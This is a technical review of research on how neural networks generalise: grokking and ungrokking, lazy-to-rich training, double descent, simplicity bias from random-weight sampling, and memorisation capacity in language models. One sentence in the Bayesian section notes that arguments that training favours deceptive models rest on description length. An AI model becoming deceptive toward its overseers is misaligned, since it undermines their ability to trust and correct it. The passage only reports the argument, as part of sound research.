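In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. A circuit here is a part of the network that turns inputs into scores. Raising the correct answers' scores keeps lowering the loss, which favours larger weights, while weight decay favours smaller ones. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm. Once both circuits fit the training data, training can lower both the loss and the weight decay penalty by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other.

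Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues simulated two such circuits with adjustable strengths. Test loss fell after a delay when the general circuit was more efficient but slower, fell without a delay when the two were equally fast, and never fell when the general circuit was less efficient.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Suppose that, for scores of a given size, memorising adds 1 to the squared norm for each training example, while the general circuit needs a squared norm of 1,500 however many examples there are. Memorising then has the smaller squared norm with 1,000 examples, and the general circuit has the smaller one with 3,000. Varma and colleagues call the crossover the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay raises both circuits' penalties in proportion, so it should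 shorten the delay before generalisation without changing the critical dataset size.

### Returning to memorisation

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on one-layer Transformers that added modulo 113. The first was that memorising a larger dataset requires a larger weight norm to produce the same scores. They confirmed this by training networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. Networks that used the general method showed no such increase. However, the norm needed for the same scores varied widely between random starts, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than general ones.

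The second prediction was that a network could lose the general method. The researchers trained networks on the full addition table until the networks added perfectly, then continued training them on a small part of it. The networks already got all of these remaining examples right. Below a certain dataset size, test error rose from zero to almost 100% while training error stayed at zero, an effect the researchers call ungrokking. The final test error hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as the third prediction stated. Most of the other arithmetic tasks they tried showed the same pattern.

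Ungrokking shows that "simple" can mean having a short description or having a small weight norm, and that the two can disagree. When a network that has learned the rule for addition is trained further on a small enough dataset, it goes back to memorising. The rule still fits perfectly and its description is just as short, but memorising a few hundred answers takes smaller weights. Weight decay favours a small norm, so it favours the solution with the shorter description only when there is enough data.

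The fourth prediction, which the theory allowed but did not require, was that evenly matched circuits could coexist. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with intermediate test error after a delay, including one at 17%.

The critical dataset size depends on a network's starting weights as well as on efficiency. Networks starting from random weights needed roughly 2,000 examples to reach a test error of about 30%, but networks that had already learned to add needed only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concede that the concept of a critical dataset size is oversimplified.

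### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division experiment. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) also used none when they trained a Transformer on 40% of a division table modulo 96. Their network reached zero training error after about 5,000 steps and generalised at about 100,000. So some implicit bias can produce grokking without weight decay.

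In Power and colleagues' experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation. Switching off random units during training worked in place of weight decay, but penalising the sum of absolute weights did not.

Rounding errors may explain part of this disagreement. The usual classification loss never reaches zero in theory, but it can on a computer. With two classes and 32-bit numbers, 1 + e^(−17) rounds to exactly 1, so the loss becomes zero once the correct class scores about 17 higher than the other. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that such errors can stop a network from learning before it generalises. With more precise numbers, or a slower-growing function in the loss, fully connected networks and Transformers generalised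 on all the common grokking tasks. The modified loss produced grokking without regularisation, and the weight norm did not have to fall.

Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that an implicit bias of gradient descent also favours the general circuit, with weight decay adding to it. One candidate for this bias is a preference for large margins, as in separable classification. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites a proof that the rotation method maximises the margin on modular addition. If gradient descent does prefer large margins, continued training could move towards the rotation method without a penalty on the weights, although the theorems for deep networks guarantee only a stationary point.

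### From fixed features to learned ones

Another explanation is that the network may first fit the labels while its features stay almost fixed, as in linear regression, and only later change its features to suit the task. Theorists call these the lazy and rich regimes. Training can start in the lazy regime if a slight change in the weights changes the output a lot.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 23. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on 90% of the pairs, using plain gradient descent, squared loss and no weight decay. The network grokked while the norm of its weights rose. Squared loss has fixed targets, so the rise can't be due to ever-growing output scores.

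They could also control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. If the constant is 1,000, the unscaled output has to change by only 0.001 to change the final output by 1, so the features hardly need to change. A large constant lengthened the delay, and a small one removed it. This also worked on the Transformer task that Nanda and colleagues had studied. The delay therefore depends partly on how training is set up.

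Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that such a change of regime can be sharp. Their theorem covers smooth homogeneous networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay. If α is the scale of the starting weights and λ is the weight decay, the change comes around

time = ln α / λ,

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Until then, weight decay shrinks the weights as α · e^(−λ · time) but barely changes their direction. The weights are still large enough for tiny changes of direction to fit the labels. Once their scale is close to 1, this no longer works, and training moves towards a large margin for the network as a whole. With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, the change comes at about 4,600. Halving the weight decay doubles the wait.

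One of their examples is a linear classifier with coefficients of the form u² − v², like the regression with label noise in the previous section. It was trained on 256 examples whose labels depended on 3 of 100,000 features. The early solution had the largest margin for its Euclidean norm. It spread its weight over many features and predicted badly. Later training favoured a small sum of absolute coefficients, and test error fell to zero.

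With different data, the same change of regime made predictions worse. When a wide gap in the ordinary sense separated the classes, the early solution made no test errors, but after the change, test error rose to nearly 50%, the level of guessing. Lyu and colleagues call this "misgrokking". In both examples the late solution is simpler by the network's own norm, but it predicts better only when that norm suits the data.

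Lyu and colleagues also report that training on modular addition without weight decay still led to perfect generalisation, but gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the two stages as a fast fit to the training data, then a slow drift among solutions that fit it perfectly. The one-equation regression with weight decay behaved the same way.

Delayed generalisation does not always require learning new features. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression, where the features are fixed, and also induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the norm often changes together with grokking, but that the causal relationship is unclear.

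### Grokking and double descent

In Power and colleagues' division experiment, test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell in a second descent over training time. Davies and Langosco (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, propose that grokking and double descent both occur because a network learns different patterns at different speeds. In double descent, quickly learned rules of thumb already predict fairly well, and patterns learned more slowly improve on them after a period of overfitting. In grokking, the quick rules are almost useless and the slowly learned pattern predicts perfectly, so the late improvement is much larger. They also found a small double descent within a grokking run.

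This agrees with the slow-feature account of double descent on images. Jeffares and colleagues also measured the effective number of parameters and found that in grokking, as in double descent, the number on training inputs diverges from the number on test inputs.

de Mello Koch and Ghosh suggest instead that training first fits the data and then compresses it. They found that the second descent in test error began at about the same time as generalisation. This match is weak evidence, because both times describe the network's performance on the same test examples. They also estimated how much information the hidden layers kept about the input, and this began to fall at about the same time, which is more independent support for compression.

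In grokking, the general rule gives the correct label for every training example, so the network can drop its memorised answers without making training mistakes. In the image experiments, the network has to keep fitting the random wrong labels, or its training error would rise. Chou and colleagues found that the temporary loss of test accuracy on images grew as they increased label noise from 10% to 20%, whereas grokking needs no wrong labels. So a network can replace memorisation with a simpler rule on modular addition, but this doesn't show that the same change causes the second descent on noisy images.

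Shah's earlier objection to double descent over training time concerned memorised noise, so it doesn't apply to grokking. Shah is one of the researchers who proposed the efficiency account.

### Larger models and other tasks

Grokking is not limited to arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on image, language and molecule tasks, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. But researchers often produced it on images by starting with unusually large weights, and Kumar and colleagues could remove the delay on handwritten digits by scaling the network's output. These experiments show that grokking can occur on non-arithmetic data, but they don't show that it is common in ordinary training.

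The amount of training data is another reason to expect less delayed generalisation in large models. Nanda and colleagues trained a Transformer to add five-digit numbers. Training and test loss fell together when every step used new random examples, but with only 700 examples the network memorised them first and generalised later. A model that sees enough varied data has little chance to memorise before it generalises.

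Large models also learn many skills at once. Varma and colleagues expect the circuits for these skills to vary widely in speed and efficiency, whereas modular addition has two separate groups of circuits. Many small transitions at different times would together look like steady progress. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that test curves in large-scale training usually follow training curves closely. It adds that some other desirable qualities can keep improving after ordinary test performance levels off, so a smooth test curve does not rule out later changes inside a model.

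### When still longer training undoes the gain

Generalisation may not last if training continues. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) extended training without weight decay to about ten million steps. The network grokked, but its test performance later collapsed while it was still training on the original dataset. This collapse differs from ungrokking, which requires a smaller dataset and which Varma and colleagues attribute to weight decay.

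*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash, 2026) reports the same collapse in a three-layer network trained on a subset of MNIST and in a Transformer trained on modular addition. In both, test accuracy fell back to chance while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The collapse coincided with a few unusually large eigenvalues in randomly shuffled copies of the weight matrices, which Prakash interprets as a sign of harmful structure in the weights. Other measures that had tracked the earlier phases did not detect the collapse.

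Varma and colleagues saw a milder late reversal with weight decay. One of their networks, trained on 1,532 examples, reached perfect test accuracy after about 18 million epochs, but its test loss began to rise at about 32 million, which they could not explain.

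## Networks drawn at random until one fits

Preferences for large margins and flat minima come from the training algorithm. But training may not need to select simple functions if most weight settings that fit the data compute them, since almost any way of finding a fit would then find a simple one. To test this, researchers draw all of a network's weights at random, discard the network unless it fits every training example, and repeat. If the networks they keep predict as well as trained ones, the preference for simple functions comes from how weights map to functions, and gradient descent only speeds up the search.

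### How weights map to functions

In a simple example, a single unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs, because each of the four input pairs can have either output. The table gives the probability that the unit computes each function when w₁, w₂ and b are independent random numbers between −1 and 1.

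| Function | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| Always 0, always 1 | 27.1% |
| AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) and its opposite | 2.1% |
| Ten others, including OR (1 if either input is 1) | 4.2% |
| "Exactly one input is 1" and its opposite | 0% |

Suppose the training data consist of the pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all with label 0. The only functions that fit are "always 0" and AND. Of the random draws that fit, 93% compute "always 0" and 7% compute AND, so a network drawn this way will probably predict 0 for (1, 1). This preference doesn't come from a training algorithm. But it isn't exactly a preference for simplicity, because a random draw is twice as likely to compute OR as AND, and the two are equally complicated.

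Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a larger case, a network with seven inputs of 0 or 1 and two hidden layers of 40 units. The inputs have 128 combinations, which allow 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers sampled up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The most common function had a probability of about 1%, and the function ranked r had about 1/r of that. If this pattern holds for the functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

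Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated each function's description length by compressing its list of 128 outputs, and all the common functions had short descriptions. Common functions also tended to have short logical formulas and outputs that changed less when an input changed. So in this small network, description length and a form of smoothness roughly agree.

### The simplicity bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a general bound on mappings from random inputs to outputs,

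P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of its description length in bits. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The highest probability a function can have therefore falls exponentially with its description length. If a = 1 and b = 0, a 10-bit function can have a probability of at most about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit function at most about one in a million.

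Functions that appear often in random draws can have short codes. If more common functions get shorter codes, a function that appears once in 1,000 draws needs only about ten bits. Anyone who knows the network can work out the codes, so those ten bits plus a description of the network fully describe the function. This bound on the function's description length is informative only if the mapping from weights to functions has a short description compared with the functions, and if many weight settings give the same function.

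The bound sets only an upper limit, which a network that produced every function equally often would also satisfy. It therefore doesn't prove that a network produces simple functions more often than complex ones. The evidence for that comes from sampling.

If training picks functions in proportion to their probability under random weights, the preference leads to a guarantee on test error. Let P(S) be the probability that a random network fits all n training labels. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

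−ln(1 − expected test error) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1).

With 10,000 examples and P(S) = e^(−1000), the expected error is at most 9.6%, with 95% confidence. If random networks fit the labels no more often than coin flips would, P(S) is 2^(−10,000) and the limit rises to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The guarantee assumes that stochastic gradient descent samples the perfect fits "close to uniformly", as Valle Pérez and colleagues informally put it.

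### Trained networks compared with random ones

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In Bayesian terms, the prior is the probability of each function under random weights, and the posterior is its probability after discarding every function that doesn't fit the data. They asked whether training reaches each function about as often as its posterior probability implies.

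Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and was trained on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training data. They trained the network a million times from different random weights, stopping each run at the first epoch with zero training error. Drawing random networks until one fitted all 10,000 images would have been impossible, so they instead sampled a million times from a Gaussian process, a formula for the predictions of an infinitely wide network with random weights.

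The trained networks had an average test error of 1.88%, and the Gaussian process 1.61%. Both methods produced 913 of the same functions, which made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. The probabilities the two methods gave for a function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimisers, and on pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data.

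A factor of ten is small on this scale but can matter in practice. In one set of runs with Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. They argue that the mapping explains why overparameterised networks generalise at all, while the optimiser and its settings explain why some generalise better than others.

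The agreement may also be weaker evidence about whole functions than it appears from the figures. Mingard and colleagues found that the chance of a mistake varied greatly from image to image, and mistakes on different images were roughly independent. Two methods that tend to make mistakes on the same few images will then give similar probabilities to most of the common functions. A larger test set would be a stricter check, but doubling its size requires roughly squaring the number of samples.

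Agreement was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, which is close to the usual setting for double descent over training time. The trained networks then had a test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the training runs, so training had reached many functions that random weights would almost never produce. These runs also stopped as soon as they fitted the data, near the point where test error peaks in double descent, so this comparison can't show whether further training would have narrowed the gap.

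For correctly labelled digits, Mingard and colleagues also continued some runs with the optimiser Adagrad for 64 epochs after training error reached zero. Agreement with random sampling was very similar with and without the extra training.

### Weakening the preference

A network that favours simple functions might generalise well for some other reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the strength of the preference. They used ten-layer networks on the same seven-input problem, with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. Increasing the spread of the random weights makes complex functions more common in these networks, but makes almost no difference in networks with ReLU units.

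The preference for simple functions must be strong enough to outweigh the greater number of complex ones. The number of functions with a description length of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), 100-bit functions are together about a million times as likely as 0-bit functions, even though each one is much less likely.

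With a weight spread of 1, the higher probability of each simple function and the larger number of complex ones nearly cancelled out. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random networks nearly always computed one. Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until training error reached zero. When the target function was simple, the networks with the larger spread did much worse on the other 64, so gradient descent had not made up for their weaker bias toward simple functions. When the target was very complex, both kinds did badly.

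They also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its probability under random weights by the chance that its most accurate functions would fit a random training set. The predictions closely matched the results from the trained networks for both weight spreads.

On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, test error also rose with the spread of the starting weights and the number of layers. These results are weaker evidence than the prediction for the seven-input problem, because the scale of the starting weights also affects how a network trains, while that prediction uses no information about the path training takes. In the grokking experiments, for instance, large starting weights kept a network's features almost fixed for longer.

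Mingard and colleagues expect that gradient descent adds useful biases beyond those that come from the mapping, particularly by learning features, and that these added biases matter for the performance of large models.

### Guess and check on a few images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew networks at random until one fit the training data, instead of using a formula, a method they call guess and check. It works only with very few examples, because coin flips match 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in about four billion.

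Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of digits or photographs after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. They drew each weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The network could fit its training data and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, yet the random networks that fitted had test errors similar to those of trained ones. The researchers concluded that good solutions take up more of the space of weights than bad ones, which they call the volume hypothesis. For larger training sets they used other methods without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping improvements. These methods also generalised about as well as gradient descent, but they don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

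In slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues explain that they compared only networks with similar training loss, after scaling every layer to the same norm. Without this matching, stochastic gradient descent would do "much much better", because most random fits have a higher loss. But reaching a lower scaled loss is one way gradient descent could select better fits, so matching the losses removes part of the effect in question.

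Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and starting weights between −1 and 1, trained networks had an average test error of 16.4% and random networks 17.2%. With standard starting weights, which depend on the size of each layer, the trained networks' error fell to 3.7%, while the random networks' error barely changed.

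The larger weights produce very large scores, so the gradients nearly vanish as soon as every training example is on the correct side of the boundary. Training then stops with some examples still very close to the boundary. The larger weights don't affect random drawing, because rescaling a layer doesn't change this network's predictions.

Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from random networks that already fitted all 16 training images. Further training lowered the test error in almost every case, and the networks ended with about the same errors and margins as those trained in the usual way. This supports the claim that training past zero training error selects simpler models, if "simple" means a large margin relative to how steeply the network's output changes. The result is also consistent with the theory of separable classification.

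They then separated the effects of width and depth by enlarging three kinds of small network.

| Change | Trained networks | Random networks that fit | Chance that a random network fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | Test error falls | Test error hardly changes | Unchanged |
| More depth | Test error rises or stays the same | Test error rises | Falls |

The benefit of width therefore came from gradient descent, which found larger margins in wider networks. The harm from depth came mostly from the mapping, because random networks suffered from it too. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width also helped random networks. Peleg and Hein attribute this result to how the losses were matched, because scaling by the norm of each layer doesn't allow a fair comparison between networks of different widths. The same networks showed the opposite trend when the loss was scaled differently.

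Peleg and Hein don't conclude that depth is always harmful, since deeper networks often do better with more data. They couldn't test this with random networks because it would have taken too much computation.

### Larger networks

Theory can cover networks too large for guess and check. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D with weights drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit the data. Suppose a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can compute the correct answers. Then with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network is noticeably wrong is at most about

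w · d · W · D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights.

The proof relies on the number of ways to place the small network inside the large one. The surplus units can have many incoming weights without affecting the output, as long as their outgoing weights are close to zero. One good small network therefore corresponds to a large volume of good large networks. Madhow and Wang note that earlier proofs for deep networks required weights from a fixed list of values, and that most of them also required correct labels.

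Their own result allows some wrong labels, but its guarantee is then weak. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the error limit for sufficiently deep networks is about W · ε. At a width of 1,000, this limit is useful only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. Both limits rise with W, so they can explain why a large network does little worse than a small one, but not why it does better.

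Random guessing has also worked on much larger networks, but only on ones that were already trained. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made small random changes to the weights of language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In larger models, a greater share of the changes improved results on tasks such as arithmetic puzzles. For models of up to 8 billion weights, having the 50 best altered versions vote on answers matched or beat standard methods of further training in most cases, although part of the gain came from better formatting of answers.

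Good solutions were far too rare near untrained weights to find this way. The experiment therefore shows that good solutions can fill much of the space around weights that gradient descent has already found, but not whether they fill much of the whole space.

### A Bayesian account of double descent

Hubinger's argument that longer training makes more models reachable also has a Bayesian version, in which the learner always picks the reachable hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. At first, it finds hypotheses that fit the data better and better, which Hubinger calls the "likelihood descent". Past the interpolation threshold, it moves from one perfect fit to another with a higher prior probability, in a "prior descent".

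Suppose there are 100 training examples with two classes, and ten labels are wrong. Each hypothesis has a score equal to its description length in bits, which comes from the prior, plus 7 bits for every training mistake, which come from the likelihood. The hypothesis with the lowest score has the highest posterior probability.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Training mistakes | Total at 7 bits per mistake | Total at 3 bits per mistake |
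|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule | 5 | 30 | 215 | 95 |
| List of all 100 labels, guessing elsewhere | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| True rule | 40 | 10 | 110 | 70 |
| True rule plus a list of ten exceptions | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The learner chooses the crude rule when it can reach nothing else, the list once it can reach that, and the true rule with exceptions once it can reach everything. Its test error, measured against the correct labels, goes from 25% to 50% to zero. The last step is a prior descent, because the list and the true rule with exceptions both fit perfectly and the latter is shorter.

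One commenter replied that this needs a special order of events, in which the learner overfits only because it cannot yet reach the better hypothesis. The commenter added that Bayesian methods tend to do badly when their set of hypotheses leaves out the truth. Hubinger agreed that this was the model. In the example, a learner that could reach all four hypotheses from the start would choose the true rule with exceptions right away, with no peak.

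The commenter also objected that the prior, like the weight penalty in Shah's argument, acts from the start, so a Bayesian learner might never fit the training data perfectly because the prior could rule out memorisation. The last column of the table shows an example. With a penalty of 3 bits per mistake, which is equivalent to expecting about one wrong label in nine, the learner goes from the crude rule to the true rule and never memorises anything. Hubinger accepted the objection for true Bayesian methods but thought that current machine learning might give the prior too little weight relative to fitting the data.

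Another commenter asked whether double descent would still appear if a learner averaged its predictions over the whole posterior instead of choosing one model. If not, the effect might be an artefact of optimisation. Linear regression answers this for model size. With a bell-curve prior on the weights, the averaged prediction is the same as that of ridge regression, with a penalty set by the assumed noise level. Assuming no noise gives the minimum-norm solution, with its full peak at the threshold, while assuming the correct noise level gives the penalty that Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved removes the peak. So double descent over size can occur without optimisation, but in this case it comes from treating noisy labels as exact. Keeping only networks that fit every label also treats the labels as exact.

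The random-drawing experiments also limit how much of the effect of network size the prior can explain. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect the probabilities of functions to change little with the number of weights once a network can express them all, and Peleg and Hein found that extra width barely helped random networks. If this prior alone caused the second descent in trained networks, test error should level off soon after the threshold. Any continued improvement with width would have to come at least partly from gradient descent, or from a prior that changes as the network grows.

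A third commenter questioned whether the prior favours short descriptions, since gradient descent might favour smooth functions instead. The distinction matters because arguments that training favours deceptive models depend on description length. The evidence for short descriptions is most direct in the seven-input networks, where researchers could compress a function's complete list of outputs. For image networks, they relied on how many images lie close to a boundary between classes, which is closer to a measure of smoothness.

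## Language and image generators near their memory limits

Most of the networks described so far could fit all their training data. Large language models usually can't, because they train on far more text than they can memorise. They come closer to the interpolation threshold when developers train them repeatedly on a small amount of data. Image generators can also start to memorise their training images, and training them for longer then makes them worse.

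### What an exact fit to text would require

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss on a token, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave that token, so a token given a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. An exact fit to the training text would have zero loss on every token. But the same words can be followed by different ones. After "She ordered a", one document has "coffee" and another has "taxi". Even a model that predicted English as well as possible would have to memorise which document contains which word to reach zero loss.

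Training usually gives a language model little chance to fit its data perfectly. If the model sees each passage only once, its loss at every step measures how well it predicts text it has not yet trained on. Training loss and test loss therefore fall together, and the question of which perfect fit training selects does not arise.

### Measuring capacity in bits

Even with many passes through the text, a model could memorize only a limited amount. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by training small language models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so encoding it without the model takes 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, encoding that token takes only 1 bit,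 so the model has stored 10 bits about it.

The total information stored rose with the number of strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

These figures are lower limits, because gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the strings. They also depend on the model and the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight for very small Transformers trained on random data.

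### How far large models are from the threshold

Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, released in 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store about 29 billion bits. Suppose that 2 bits per token remain unpredictable even to a model that has learned every general pattern in the text. An exact fit then requires 30 trillion bits, about 1,000 times the model's capacity. In general,

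bits required / capacity = tokens per weight × unpredictable bits per token / 3.6.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 tokens per weight as the standard recommendation for making the best use of limited computing power. Morris and colleagues say that all contemporary language models are trained on at least 100 tokens per weight.

| Case | Tokens per weight | Bits required / capacity |
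|---|---|---|
| Interpolation threshold | 1.8 | 1 |
| Standard recommendation | 20 | 11 |
| Low end of contemporary models | 100 | 56 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 1,875 | 1,040 |

A larger model trained on the same number of tokens per weight is just as far from the threshold. If the capacity were 0.8 bits per weight, every ratio in the last column would be 4.5 times as large.

Models can still memorise particular passages. In this example, 29 billion bits could store about 0.1% of the training text exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examined word-for-word memorisation in models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Most of this memorisation formed early in training, at the same time as general language ability, and larger models fitted their training data more closely.

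### Double descent when the data outgrow the model

Morris and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of web text. To separate memorisation from general knowledge, they subtracted what a reference model trained on much more text could already predict. Test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once that information exceeded the capacity. They suggest that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, and so learns general patterns.

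Limited memory could favour short descriptions, but not by selecting among perfect fits, because the second descent occurs here when the training set has become too large to fit exactly. A second descent doesn't always mean that the model has found a pattern. Morris and colleagues also saw one on random strings, where the best possible prediction gives every token the same probability. Test loss on these strings can fall only because the model becomes less confident in its wrong predictions.

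### Storing examples or storing features

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study at the AI company Anthropic, examined the inside of a much smaller model during this change. The researchers trained the model to compress each list of 10,000 numbers into two numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each position in the list is a feature, and each feature is non-zero in about one list in 1,000.

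The two compressed numbers can be plotted as a point. With few training examples, the points for the examples formed the corners of a regular polygon, and the features showed no clear arrangement. With many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon, and the model largely ignored the rest. Test loss peaked between these extremes. The norm of the weights fell sharply as the model changed from storing examples to storing features. Two numbers can't represent 10,000 features without error, and this error acted as noise even though the data had no wrong labels.

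Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the result, tested what makes a model switch from memorizing examples to learning general features. If the model switches because it runs out of room for examples, stronger weight decay should make it switch at a smaller dataset size, but Jermyn found no such effect. Models started learning general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data, however rare it was. This is some evidence against Morris and colleagues' explanation, although the pattern was less clear in models that compressed the list into more than two numbers.

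Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The model stored that example in place of one of the five features, so even a little repetition can displace general knowledge.

### Training on repeated text

Training repeatedly on the same text is becoming more common because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues studied this by training models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on only 200 million tokens. They estimated that, however large the model, test loss would not fall below 3.43 nats, or about 5 bits, per token. If that is the unpredictable part of the text, fitting all the tokens exactly requires storing about a billion bits. A model with 300 million weights can store about that much, so the models in these experiments fall on both sides of the estimated threshold.

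With the usual weight decay, too many epochs raised test loss. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, the largest model did worse than one with 600 million weights. Models with up to five times the estimated capacity needed showed no second descent, but the best runs stopped after a limited number of epochs, so they didn't test exact fits. When Kim and colleagues also tuned weight decay, the best value for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual value, and test loss then fell steadily as model size increased. They note that this matches the theory for linear regression, where the best penalty removes the peak. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay reduces the measured overfitting penalty from repetition by about 70%.

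In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained language models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Test loss fell for about 9 to 14 epochs, then rose while training loss continued to fall. They attribute the late rise to variance, based on a theory of random-feature models. In that theory, when the number of weights equals the number of examples, variance eventually grows with the square root of training time, even without label noise. Averaging several models reduces the variance. In one experiment, four averaged language models outperformed a single model of twice the width that used the same computing power.

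Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with the same amount of fresh text. They fitted the extra loss, in bits per byte of text, with

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (epochs − 1) × weights / unique tokens.

For a model with a billion weights trained for five epochs on a billion unique tokens, z is 4 and the extra loss is about 0.09. With a tenth as many weights, the extra loss is less than 0.01. A second epoch helped nearly as much as training on fresh text, but later epochs helped less.

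Chai and Xiong trained models for multiple epochs on a fixed billion tokens of unique text. Test loss was lowest at about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million weights and at about 4 epochs for one with 2 billion. The smaller model could store only about a tenth of the bits needed for an exact fit, assuming 4 to 5 unpredictable bits per token. Repetition can therefore raise test loss well before the threshold for an exact fit, as in the classical U-shaped curve.

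### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can go well past the threshold. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Each run had 51,200 training steps with one example per step, so runs with more epochs used fewer distinct examples. The table shows the share of training tokens the model predicted correctly and its average score on three sets of difficult mathematics and science questions.

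| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B: tokens correct | Olmo3-7B: score | Qwen3-4B: tokens correct | Qwen3-4B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

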